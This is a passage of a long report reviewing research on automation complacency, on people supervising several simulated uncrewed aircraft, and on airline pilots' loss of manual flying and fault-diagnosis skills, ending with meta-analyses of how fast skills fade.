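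These figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that harm builds up steadily. In an aircraft it may not. Suppose a failure is harmless for two minutes and then causes a crash. A supervisor who checks every two minutes catches every failure in time, and checking more often does not help. With any longer interval, some failures end in a crash. Under these assumptions, greater reliability does not justify checking gradually less often. The best interval stays at two minutes until failures are so rare that checking is not worth the effort. The best policy is then never to check, which leaves only an automatic response to catch a failure.

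The gauge task also had a deadline. In the replication, participants had ten seconds to react before the pointer reset itself and the failure counted as missed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind, and finds that the best strategy is the same whatever the reliability of the automation. The deadline may help to explain this. By that standard, people with constantly good automation did monitor inefficiently, so Moray and Inagaki's objection does not fully justify their monitoring. But they became more efficient with time, the opposite of what one would expect if the automation's good record had been making them complacent.

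### Is complacency an explanation at all?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel attacked the concept of complacency more broadly in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They called it a folk model, an everyday notion that seems to explain what happened but only renames it. For example, an investigator may conclude that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. No evidence could count against such a claim, and it can be applied to almost any accident in which somebody overlooked something. Merritt and colleagues similarly describe research that infers complacency only from missed errors as somewhat circular.

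The criticism is fair for much everyday use of the word "complacency". Gawron quotes the US incident-reporting system's definition, "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance". An investigator could hardly measure that state of mind after a crash.

In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust, three related concepts that faced the same criticism. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the outcome and use them to make predictions that might fail. The attention account gives complacency the same defence. It predicts that people will look less at an automated display when a manual task competes with it, and an eye tracker can test this before any failure occurs. For example, the finding that people's checking partly recovered over two hours counts against one version of the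 theory.

The reply works only if researchers state in advance how much checking is enough, and in most of the experiments they did not. The results show that people get worse at detecting problems under certain conditions, but seldom that they were managing their attention badly, given everything else they had to do.

### From the laboratory to a certified aircraft

The better automation in the gauge experiments failed 12 times an hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours, who tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Those systems fail 120 million times less often than the automation in the experiments. At that rate, a supervisor who watched three aircraft at once for 1,500 hours a year could expect one failure in about 2,200 years.

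Nobody can run an experiment with failures that rare, and engineers have trouble even confirming the rate. Rushby, in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, says statistical testing is practical only down to a failure probability of about one in 10,000. Demonstrating one in a billion would take 114,000 years of testing. Developers of critical software therefore rely heavily on reviews and other checks of how they built it. Rushby associates a middle level of DO-178B, a standard for airborne software, with a probability of one in 100,000. If that were an hourly rate, the same supervisor would see a failure about once in 22 years.

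Lesser problems, such as bad weather, a blocked landing pad or a lost data link, will be much more common. These could keep supervisors practised at noticing problems. They could also teach supervisors to expect an alert for every problem, which would prepare them poorly for one that doesn't trigger an alert.

Laboratory miss rates are hard to apply to the job for other reasons too. Many participants were students who had used the system for only an hour or two and risked nothing by missing a gauge, and some experiments deliberately gave no alarm. Experiments with several simulated uncrewed aircraft come closer to a supervisor's work. Studies of people at work are rarer. *Understanding Is Key* describes observations of railway signallers using automation on their normal shifts. The signallers who let the automation run unmonitored for longer, and intervened less, had more faith in it but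 also understood it better. They differed from their colleagues more clearly in how well they understood the automation than in how reliable they thought it was. The researchers reproduced the laboratory findings only in part and suggested that trust in real automation may be different from trust in a laboratory system.

Signallers could learn from long use when their automation was likely to go wrong, but the first supervisors of a new aircraft will have no such history. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a thousand flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one flight in 330, though they may feel like proof that the aircraft is reliable. A supervisor who relaxes after those flights may be right about its reliability, but at that point the evidence for that has to come from the manufacturer's testing and analysis.

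## Are supervisors of several uncrewed aircraft complacent in experiments?

The evidence from experiments with several simulated aircraft is mixed. People accept more of the software's advice when it is more reliable, and their attention wanders on long, quiet missions. But few of these experiments recorded how often people missed the software's mistakes, which would be the clearest sign of complacency. Most measured workload, reaction time or how much people knew about the situation. The closest evidence from working supervisors comes from a simulation with six delivery-drone pilots, four of whom were slow to act on a change in the weather.

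### Accepting the software's advice

In an experiment at the University of Central Florida, 131 psychology students trained for about an hour and then supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones followed their routes automatically and sent back pictures. The students counted green diamonds among other shapes on some pictures, and on others checked whether the software had marked enemy tanks rather than friendly ones, which looked almost the same. The software recommended an answer each time, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to accept or change it. The recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for some students and 60 per cent for the rest.

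Students with the better software accepted far more of its recommendations. That alone does not show complacency, because a student who checked every picture perfectly would also accept more advice from software that was right more often. But early in the session, the share of recommendations that students accepted tended to be higher than the share that were correct, and by the end it tended to be lower. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by agreeing with the software. They suggested that students instead came to see judging its advice as one more chore, and so ignored it.

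With the poorer software, accuracy on the tank pictures held fairly steady for 45 minutes, then fell for an hour to almost two standard deviations below its starting level. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because students could see the drones nearing the end of their routes. The fall was smaller with the better software, but this is not clear evidence against Bainbridge, because the score counted every correct decision, including those where the student simply accepted good advice. A student who accepted everything without looking would score about 87 per cent with the better software and 60 per cent with the poorer one. Inattention therefore lowers the score less with the better software, and the scores can't be used to work out how inattentive students were.

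Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, used the same simulator and varied how often other tasks demanded attention. More frequent tasks raised workload and distress. Changing how much of the decision the software made affected how much people relied on it, but not their workload. Work on this simulator also indicates that overloaded people tend to leave more pictures unprocessed and use the automation less. The attention account of complacency predicts the opposite, that busy people will rely on automation more, but using the advice in this simulator also took some effort because people had to open each picture and respond.

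### Missed faults and false alarms

An automatic fault monitor can miss a fault or give a false alarm. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared the effects of these two errors in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Participants flew a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and watching for system faults. Some had no monitor and some had a perfect one. The others had a monitor that was 60 per cent reliable and tended either to miss faults or to give false alarms. The researchers tracked where participants looked.

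The results fitted a model that separates reliance, which means doing other work while the alarm is silent, from compliance, which means acting when it sounds. When a monitor misses faults, people rely on it less, so they check the gauges themselves and do worse at their other tasks. False alarms reduce compliance, and people deal less well with the faults. Two related experiments with unreliable monitors found the same pattern.

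Each person supervised only one aircraft, but the distinction also matters for a supervisor of several. If the alarm rarely misses a fault, supervisors are likely to rely on its silence, which is the usual worry about complacency. A more reliable aircraft can also make them doubt the alarm when it sounds. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, the alarm catches 99 per cent of faults, and it sounds falsely on one flight in 1,000. About one alarm in 11 is then real. If engineers make faults ten times rarer without improving the alarm, only about one in 100 is real. A supervisor who has learned that most alarms are false may respond slowly to a real one, even without trusting the automation too much.

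### Four quiet hours

Supervisors of highly reliable aircraft may have much less to do than the Central Florida students, who had something to do about twice a minute. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) tested people on four-hour missions that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants supervised four simulated drones, told them where to search, labelled the targets they found and ordered them to destroy hostile ones, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*.

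Participants were distracted for almost half the time, checking their phones, reading books and getting up for snacks. Over the four hours, their attention declined but they generally responded faster to the system's prompts, perhaps because of practice. The best performer watched closely for most of the mission. The second best was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1 per cent lower, because he returned to the screen often enough to help the software when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the mission.

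Distraction may still impair performance. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, which appears to report the same experiment, Hart (2010) found that people who paid more attention generally performed better, especially at tracking targets. Looking back every so often worked partly because these missions tolerated some delay, but some aircraft faults would not.

Bored participants also did more than the mission required, spending 11 per cent of their time giving commands and doing other tasks in the simulation when only 5 per cent was needed. Hart found that the busier participants were better at finding and destroying targets but hindered the software's tracking. Boredom may lead some supervisors to interfere with automation that is working well, a risk that counting missed failures would not reveal.

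The same laboratory then tested whether chimes could draw supervisors' attention back to the task. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave nine MIT students two four-hour sessions supervising four simulated vehicles, one session with chimes at varying intervals and one without. The chimes did not improve performance overall, and they confused some students who were already watching. The most distracted student scored above average with the chimes, but the group as a whole was distracted only 12 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent in the earlier study.

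Because two similar experiments produced such different figures, either figure is a poor guide to how distracted real supervisors would be. The nine students were, on average, not prone to boredom, and a $250 gift card for the best performer gave them a reason to try. Their boredom scores did not predict their performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score. This experiment therefore gives little support for choosing supervisors by a boredom questionnaire.

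### Working delivery-drone pilots

The most realistic experiment used Wing's own pilots, screens and delivery simulator. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) analysed two one-hour trials by each of six pilots. Each pilot had an average of about 27 to 31 drones in the air in the first trial and about 76 in the second. The drones made their deliveries automatically while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather. The pilots could pause all further departures.

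The extra drones made almost no difference to the pilots' workload. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements and other signals, on a scale where scores below 20 mean too little work and scores of 60 or more mean too much. Average scores were between 28 and 30 in every condition. A standard workload model, adapted for the task, had predicted 78 with fewer drones and 92 with more. The pilots answered more than 92 per cent of questions about the situation correctly. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results debunked the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse.

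That conclusion is too strong for a study of six pilots who all did the busier trial second. Several said they had not known what to expect at first, so practice may have offset some of the difficulty of supervising more drones. The task was also unusually well suited to large numbers, because the pilots' main decision, whether to pause departures, was the same for 30 drones as for 76, and the experiment left out the option of ordering drones to land at once. The result supports having one person watch many drones when they need no individual decisions. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes earlier research by Adams that reached a similar conclusion about ground and aerial robots.

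The weather test gave a less reassuring result. About 52 minutes into each trial, the researchers changed a line of text on the screen to report high winds or low cloud, and the pilots should have paused departures. In the first trial, four of the six had not done so about two minutes later, and three still had not more than three minutes after that. The pilots did better in the second trial, when they had already seen such a change.

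The high awareness score barely reflects these failures. Each trial had 18 questions, three in each ten-minute block, and only two of them depended on whether the pilot had reacted to the weather. A pilot who missed the weather but got everything else right would score 16 out of 18, or 89 per cent. The correct answer to most of the other questions about what would happen next was that nothing would change, so a supervisor who expected every shift to be uneventful could do well on this measure.

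It is debatable whether the four pilots were complacent. They had a clear standard to meet and met it late. But the drones' software had not failed, and the weather appeared as plain text with no alarm, in place of the tools the pilots normally used. The researchers thought the briefings before the trials had influenced the result. The pilots spent most of their time watching the display of nearby aircraft, and gave the weather text only about 5 per cent of the time they spent looking at the four displays. That may have been a sensible choice, since crewed aircraft were the more frequent concern, even though it left the weather mostly unwatched. With only six pilots, the result is compatible with a true rate of late responses anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent.

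### When each aircraft needs attention

Supervision was harder when people had to deal with aircraft individually. In a simulation described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, certified pilots supervised four large aircraft fighting a wildfire. They sent commands to each aircraft, answered radio instructions and kept the aircraft clear of other traffic. They succeeded overall, but performed worse when other aircraft came too close, especially when two appeared at once in distant places.

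According to Emerson and colleagues, Adams told NASA's m:N working group that the need to communicate, rather than the number of aircraft, changed workload and performance. Her two simulations are consistent with this, since four aircraft with a busy radio strained people in a way that 76 delivery drones did not. The simulations differed in too many other ways to prove the claim, but it is relevant to air taxis, whose supervisors would have to talk to controllers.

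*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reports a NASA experiment in which 16 drone pilots flew similar missions with one, three or five aircraft. A system warned them of possible conflicts with other traffic and suggested ways to avoid them. The pilots kept a safe distance however many aircraft they had, but completed their missions far less efficiently as the number rose. They apparently gave priority to the task that had an alarm and a serious penalty for failure. The experiment therefore gives some reassurance that pilots can handle conflicts the system detects when they supervise several aircraft, but it doesn't show whether they would notice conflicts the system misses.

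Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022), in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, had participants reroute several delivery drones at once when a block of airspace closed. Automated help with the routes made participants faster and reduced their workload. They nearly always avoided the closed airspace with or without the help, so the task was too easy to show whether automation made them safer. Because of the pandemic, participants worked remotely and gave their commands by voice to a researcher who operated the controls.

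Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology ran simulations with several aircraft, showed operators still pictures of a screen with ten, and asked how many they thought they could supervise. According to Aerospace America, the operators feared that ten would badly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station, and the researchers concluded that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the task. An outside consultant took this to mean that the practical limit is four. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said more cautiously that the number depends on what the operator has to do. The operators also said they would need to leave more of the routine work to automation as the number of aircraft rose. If so, supervisors with more aircraft would have less reason to look at any one of them.

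The 2026 simulation by Wisk and NASA came closest to the planned air taxi job. One supervisor oversaw three aircraft on routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area, and controllers spoke to the supervisor during routine flights and emergencies. Wisk (2026) reported that the teams measured response times, delays in completing tasks, awareness and workload, but its announcement gives no results. Wisk nevertheless presents the exercise as evidence that one supervisor can feasibly oversee three aircraft. Without the results, outsiders cannot judge how much spare capacity the supervisors had. Wisk called the simulation a "high-workload environment", which makes it a useful test of whether three aircraft are too many at a busy moment, but complacency is more likely to develop over months of uneventful flights.

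### Reliability, numbers or competing work?

The table compares the main experiments. A dash marks a detail that the sources leave open.

| Experiment | People | Aircraft each | Session | Reliability of the software | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Central Florida | 131 students | 4 | 2 hours | 60 or 86.7 per cent | Correct decisions; acceptance of advice |
| Wickens and colleagues | – | 1 | – | 60 or 100 per cent, or no monitor | Eye movements; handling of faults; other tasks |
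| Naval Research Laboratory's SCOUT | 81 Navy student pilots | 3 | 34 minutes | Lower or higher | Accuracy; dependence on automation; trust |
| Mastracchio and colleagues | – | 4 | 4 hours | Sometimes imperfect | Attention; reaction time; mission score |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues | 9 students | 4 | Two of 4 hours | Not varied | Attention; mission score |
| Adams and colleagues | 6 Wing pilots | About 30, then 76 | Two of 1 hour | No drone faults inserted | Workload; eye movements; awareness |
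| *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* | 16 drone pilots | 1, 3 or 5 | – | Not varied | Safe separation; response time; efficiency |
| Oregon State University, wildfire | Certified pilots | 4 | – | – | Workload; awareness; attention |
| Wisk and NASA | – | 3 | – | – | Response time; workload; awareness |

Competing tasks seem to matter more than the number of aircraft. Extra aircraft caused trouble when each brought its own decisions or radio calls, but made little difference otherwise. A limit such as three aircraft per supervisor is therefore only a rough safeguard. Three air taxis cruising on fixed routes may be easy to supervise, while two that both need new clearances may be too many.

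Reliability clearly affects how much advice people accept, but it is much less clear whether it makes supervisors of several aircraft miss more of the software's mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to count only the occasions when the software was wrong and compare people who were equally busy. The experiment on SCOUT, a simulator built by the Naval Research Laboratory, was suited to separating the effects of reliability and workload. Student pilots managed three simulated helicopters with automation of higher or lower reliability, and each pilot had both light and heavy periods of messages and new targets. But 34 minutes is too short for anyone to develop the kind of trust that comes from a year without a failure.

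Failures were also far too frequent in the Central Florida experiment. Students saw about 120 recommendations in two hours, and even the better software was wrong about 16 times, or once every seven or eight minutes. That is close to the failure rate in the gauge experiments, so this experiment too probably understates how far checking could decline when failures are rare. On the other hand, it may overstate the decline because its participants were students taking part for course credit. The late responses by Wing's pilots suggest that professional experience does not remove the problem, although those pilots knew they were in a simulation.

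None of these experiments followed people for long enough to see how they respond to a system's good record. Mkrtchyan and colleagues came closest, by bringing their students back for a second session. In that session the students watched the screen closely 58 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 64 per cent over both sessions. Several said that they now knew the system better and did not need to watch it as much to feel that the mission was going well.

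## Do pilots lose flying skills when automation does the flying?

The experiments with simulated drones were too short for any skill to fade. Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for whole careers, and researchers can test them in a simulator with the automation switched off. Pilots who have flown little by hand recently fly less precisely, though they rarely lose control. They have more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position or working out which instrument is wrong. The main studies tested each pilot only once, so researchers infer any loss by comparing pilots with different amounts of practice.

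### Recent practice on a single aircraft type

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, the on-screen cue that normally shows a pilot how to steer. In cloud, they had to follow one radio beam for left-right position and another for height. The cloud was too low for a landing, so they then had to climb away on the remaining engine.

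An examiner scored each pilot, and the simulator recorded how far the aircraft strayed from the beams and how much its speed varied. Ebbatson also analysed the pilots' control movements, because a heavy aircraft responds slowly and a pilot can stay close to the beams while working the controls hard. Measuring only the flight path would miss that extra effort. He separated the movements into slow and fast components and calculated the energy in each. Pilots the examiner scored higher generally followed the beams more steadily with smaller control movements.

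All 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check, but the examiner rated 22 per cent of them as tolerable, meaning safe but not an example for others to follow. In the previous month, the pilots had flown between zero and ten extended approaches by hand, three on average. Those who had flown more of them held a steadier speed, even after Ebbatson allowed for total flying hours. The correlation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation in steadiness. Total flying hours had no predictive value. Hours on older, less automated airliners were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

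Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 74 measures of performance. Twelve of the comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone could have produced three or four. A real relationship is therefore likely, though any one of the weaker results could be due to chance.

The direction of cause is less certain. Pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and some described the choice to Ebbatson as a "catch 22", because they risk an error today if they switch off the automation and may lose the skill if they don't. Pilots who already fly well by hand may do it more often, so skill may be a cause of practice as well as a result of it.

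### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice, which avoided the problem of pilots choosing their own. An airline randomly picked 126 captains and first officers from its short-haul Airbus A320s and long-haul A340s. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous month and the long-haul pilots about three. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing at Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud.

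The researchers measured precision by the distance from the two radio beams. If a pilot's average error is m and the error varies around that average with a standard deviation of s, the combined score is

√(m² + s²).

A pilot who stays steadily to the left of the beam can get the same score as one who weaves evenly from side to side. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted precision better than any other factor in the study. Recent practice was a better predictor than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

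In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' average error was more than twice the first officers' on both beams. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence. With groups this small, the difference in the number of failures could be due to chance, but the difference in precision is too large for that.

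These captains were also about 20 years older than the first officers. The larger study addressed this by including younger long-haul pilots and older short-haul ones, and found that age and rank had only minor effects. It could not separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft, because every long-haul pilot flew an A340, which is more than four times as heavy as an A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the A340's greater inertia may even help in gusts, but the researchers acknowledged that the difference in aircraft could explain part of the gap.

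*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a further analysis of the same 126 pilots, suggests that short-haul and long-haul pilots may also have been flying in different styles. Some pilots kept correcting small errors, while others left small errors uncorrected and flew a smooth path. Short-haul pilots corrected their height continually in 78 per cent of cases, against 57 per cent for long-haul pilots. The airline's pilots had instructions to fly as accurately as possible, but some of the long-haul pilots may have been tolerating errors they could have corrected.

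Both fleets were highly automated, so the comparison could not show that automation caused the gap even if the pilots were perfectly matched on age, aircraft and style. Long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are longer. The comparison is good evidence that pilots fly less precisely when they get less practice, whatever the reason. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would need pilots with the same aircraft and number of landings who differ only in how much they fly by hand. Ideally, they would randomly assign pilots to more or less hand flying for several months and test them before and after. Ebbatson's study comes closer to this than the Airbus studies because all his pilots flew the same aircraft type for one airline, but he did not control how much they practised.

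### Navigating and finding faults

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 volunteer Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a NASA simulator. The researchers varied which automation was available and tested the pilots' control of the aircraft separately from the thinking that manual flight requires.

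Pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. On the arrival, with both the autopilot and the flight director off, they missed one of 48 assigned courses, seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes. With all the automation on, they missed no courses, four speeds and one altitude. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 16 pilots only a large difference would have been. Pilots had more trouble with the climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

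These results are compatible with Ebbatson's, because Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was off by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. Their count would leave out a six-knot variation in speed that would make a pilot look rusty in Ebbatson's data.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. Pilots had to navigate from one radio beacon to the next with paper charts. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment, but the pilots had more difficulty keeping track of the flight. Four did not begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise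 without an error of this kind.

Finally, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
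| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots nearly always noticed a problem but were less reliable at checking it and preventing its consequences. All five who did not compare altimeters strayed from their altitude. Of the 16 pilots, 15 eventually worked out that the airspeed readings were false, but by then half of the 16 had set off the stall warning at least four times, and one had done so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspected that such training covers only a few familiar faults.

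Unequal practice may partly explain why the pilots' thinking skills seemed to have faded more than their hand control. Eleven of them at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, while none ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone. But practice is probably not the whole explanation, since only two also turned off the flight director when they practised, and the group still controlled the aircraft reasonably well without it. Older research on forgetting also suggests that thinking skills fade faster than hand control.

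Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggested that these pilots had lost the skill because they had stopped following the flight closely when the computer navigated. But a single session is not enough to tell whether the errors came from skill lost over years or from inattention during the test.

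### What the Asiana crash can show

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, which Strauch discussed, as an example of inadequate manual flying. The official findings are less specific about flying skill. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), investigators found that the crew misunderstood the automation, monitored the speed poorly and did not abandon the landing correctly.

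A single crash cannot reveal a decline in pilots' flying skills because it provides only one measurement. Investigators can establish from recorded data that an aircraft slowed down and that its autothrottle was not correcting the speed, but not how well its pilots would have flown five years earlier or after a year of regular hand flying.

The airline discouraged manual flight, so skill decay is plausible here. But even a well-practiced pilot might have failed to check the speed if they believed the autothrottle was holding it. That pilot would have lacked knowledge of the automation's modes, and more manual flying would have helped only if it also built a habit of watching the speed. The crash is therefore stronger evidence of problems with understanding and monitoring than of lost manual flying skill.

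### The official response

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In November it published a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add simulator training in manual departures and arrivals, slow flight, stall recovery and flight with unreliable airspeed readings.

Three years after the alert, the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand more often. The Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected airlines and found that only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation flew 90 per cent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm this. Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely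 or never encountered.

None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. A pilot authorised to conduct tests for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of an error. A candidate could therefore pass without showing much skill at flying by hand.

Pilots' own estimates of their flying skills are unreliable. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but averaged below the standard for an airline pilot's licence on five basic manoeuvres. On a five-point scale where four met the standard, their averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. The take-off score needs some caution as evidence of decay, because airline pilots normally take off by hand. However, they usually follow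 a flight director, which the test removed, so they may have been out of practice at reading the basic instruments more than at moving the controls.

The auditors also found that only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. They asked the FAA for measurable standards of monitoring that airlines could use in training and tests. The FAA rejected metrics as the basis for training but promised guidance on monitoring duties, which it published as *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). *Flightpath Management* (2022) later covered manual flying, automation and monitoring together. Both documents are advice to airlines, so they do not ensure that pilots practise more.

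International regulators have also addressed the problem. A paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, called on it to address dependence on automation and develop recommendations for maintaining manual skills (ICAO, 2019). An ICAO working group later found that many pilots relied too much on automation and were weak in basic hand flying, which it blamed on insufficient training and guidance (Massy-Beresford and Broderick, *ICAO Study*). ICAO's training and licensing panel was still reviewing the problem in 2026 (Straume, 2026, *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*). The European regulator's latest bulletin, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also makes recommendations that airlines need not follow.

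Airlines do not consistently measure manual flying skill. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of just over 20 airlines in which 30 per cent admitted to knowing little about their pilots' manual proficiency. The survey is small and relies on reports from training managers and chief pilots. Some respondents added that pilots avoid hand flying because the airline's flight data system might flag their deviations. An airline that starts recording manual flying to protect the skill could therefore discourage pilots from practising it, unless they trust the airline not to penalise small errors.

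### From the cockpit to the ground

For a supervisor with no flight controls, the results on navigation and faults matter more than those on hand control. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Boeing has proposed that software check each air taxi's progress, so supervisors would have as little need to do this work as the 747 pilots had.

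No supervisor will have to navigate by radio beacon, so the exact error rates do not apply to supervisors. The instrument faults are closer to what a supervisor would face, and the 747 pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases but diagnosed only 37. A supervisor may notice fewer faults, since each pilot had only one aircraft and was following the instrument that failed. Checking could also be harder from the ground. The pilots had a second altimeter and heading indicator a few feet away, while a supervisor has only the readings that designers chose to send over the data link.

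The pilots also started with an advantage, because all 16 had received considerable training in radio navigation early in their careers, and 13 had received similar training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if future pilots receive less basic training. Friedrich (2021) repeats an older concern that pilots who begin on highly automated aircraft may never develop much manual skill. Similarly, supervisors could fail to develop much skill in diagnosing faults if an operator recruits people who have never flown and teaches them mainly to accept plans and answer alerts.

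Besides more frequent practice, Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots could maintain their thinking skills by following what the automation does, for example by working out the next step before the computer takes it. A supervisor with no controls could also do this, since it takes only a display and some spare attention. But the researchers were unsure that people could keep it up for long, because minds tend to wander when a system seldom fails.

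## How quickly do rarely used emergency skills fade?

The airline studies tested each pilot only once, so they could not show how fast a skill fades. To measure that, researchers have to train people, leave them without practice for weeks or months, and test them again. In such experiments, people lose on average about half of their training gains within six months to a year. Results vary widely, and few of the experiments involved anything like supervising an aircraft.

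### How much people lose, and when

A retention curve shows how much of a skill remains after a given time without practice. Researchers often express the loss in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. If a trained group loses one standard deviation, its average member now performs worse than about 84 per cent of the group did when training ended.

The best-known figures come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which statistically combined results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprinted the figures and repeated the analysis on research from the same years, keeping only skills that involve physical action. The table shows the average change in standard deviations, with the number of results behind each figure in brackets.

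| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, physical skills scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | −0.13 (91), for all gaps up to 7 days |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | See above |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
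| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls steadily. The rows mix different tasks, so the table is not a retention curve for any single skill, and the smaller loss by the third month doesn't mean that people recover part of a skill they forgot in two weeks. The figures for gaps of more than a year are based on very few results, and Tatel's text gives a slightly larger loss for the first column, 1.40, than the table shows.

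The columns differ sharply in the first week, where each is based on about 90 results. Arthur and colleagues found a large loss, while Tatel found almost none. Some of the tasks in Arthur's older analysis were artificial, such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. But Arthur and colleagues found that mental skills faded more than physical ones. A supervisor with no flight controls uses mostly mental skills, so Tatel's figures may underestimate how much skill a supervisor loses.

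Tatel then added newer research, for a total of 1,352 results from 457 sources. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that combined the two each fell by 0.06. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined scores.

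These estimates come from straight lines fitted to scattered data. Only 29 of the 493 gaps that Tatel examined lasted longer than six months, and the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between accuracy results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to workplace-relevant training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with time. An operator therefore can't predict a supervisor's performance very well from the time since their last practice alone.

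### What makes a skill last

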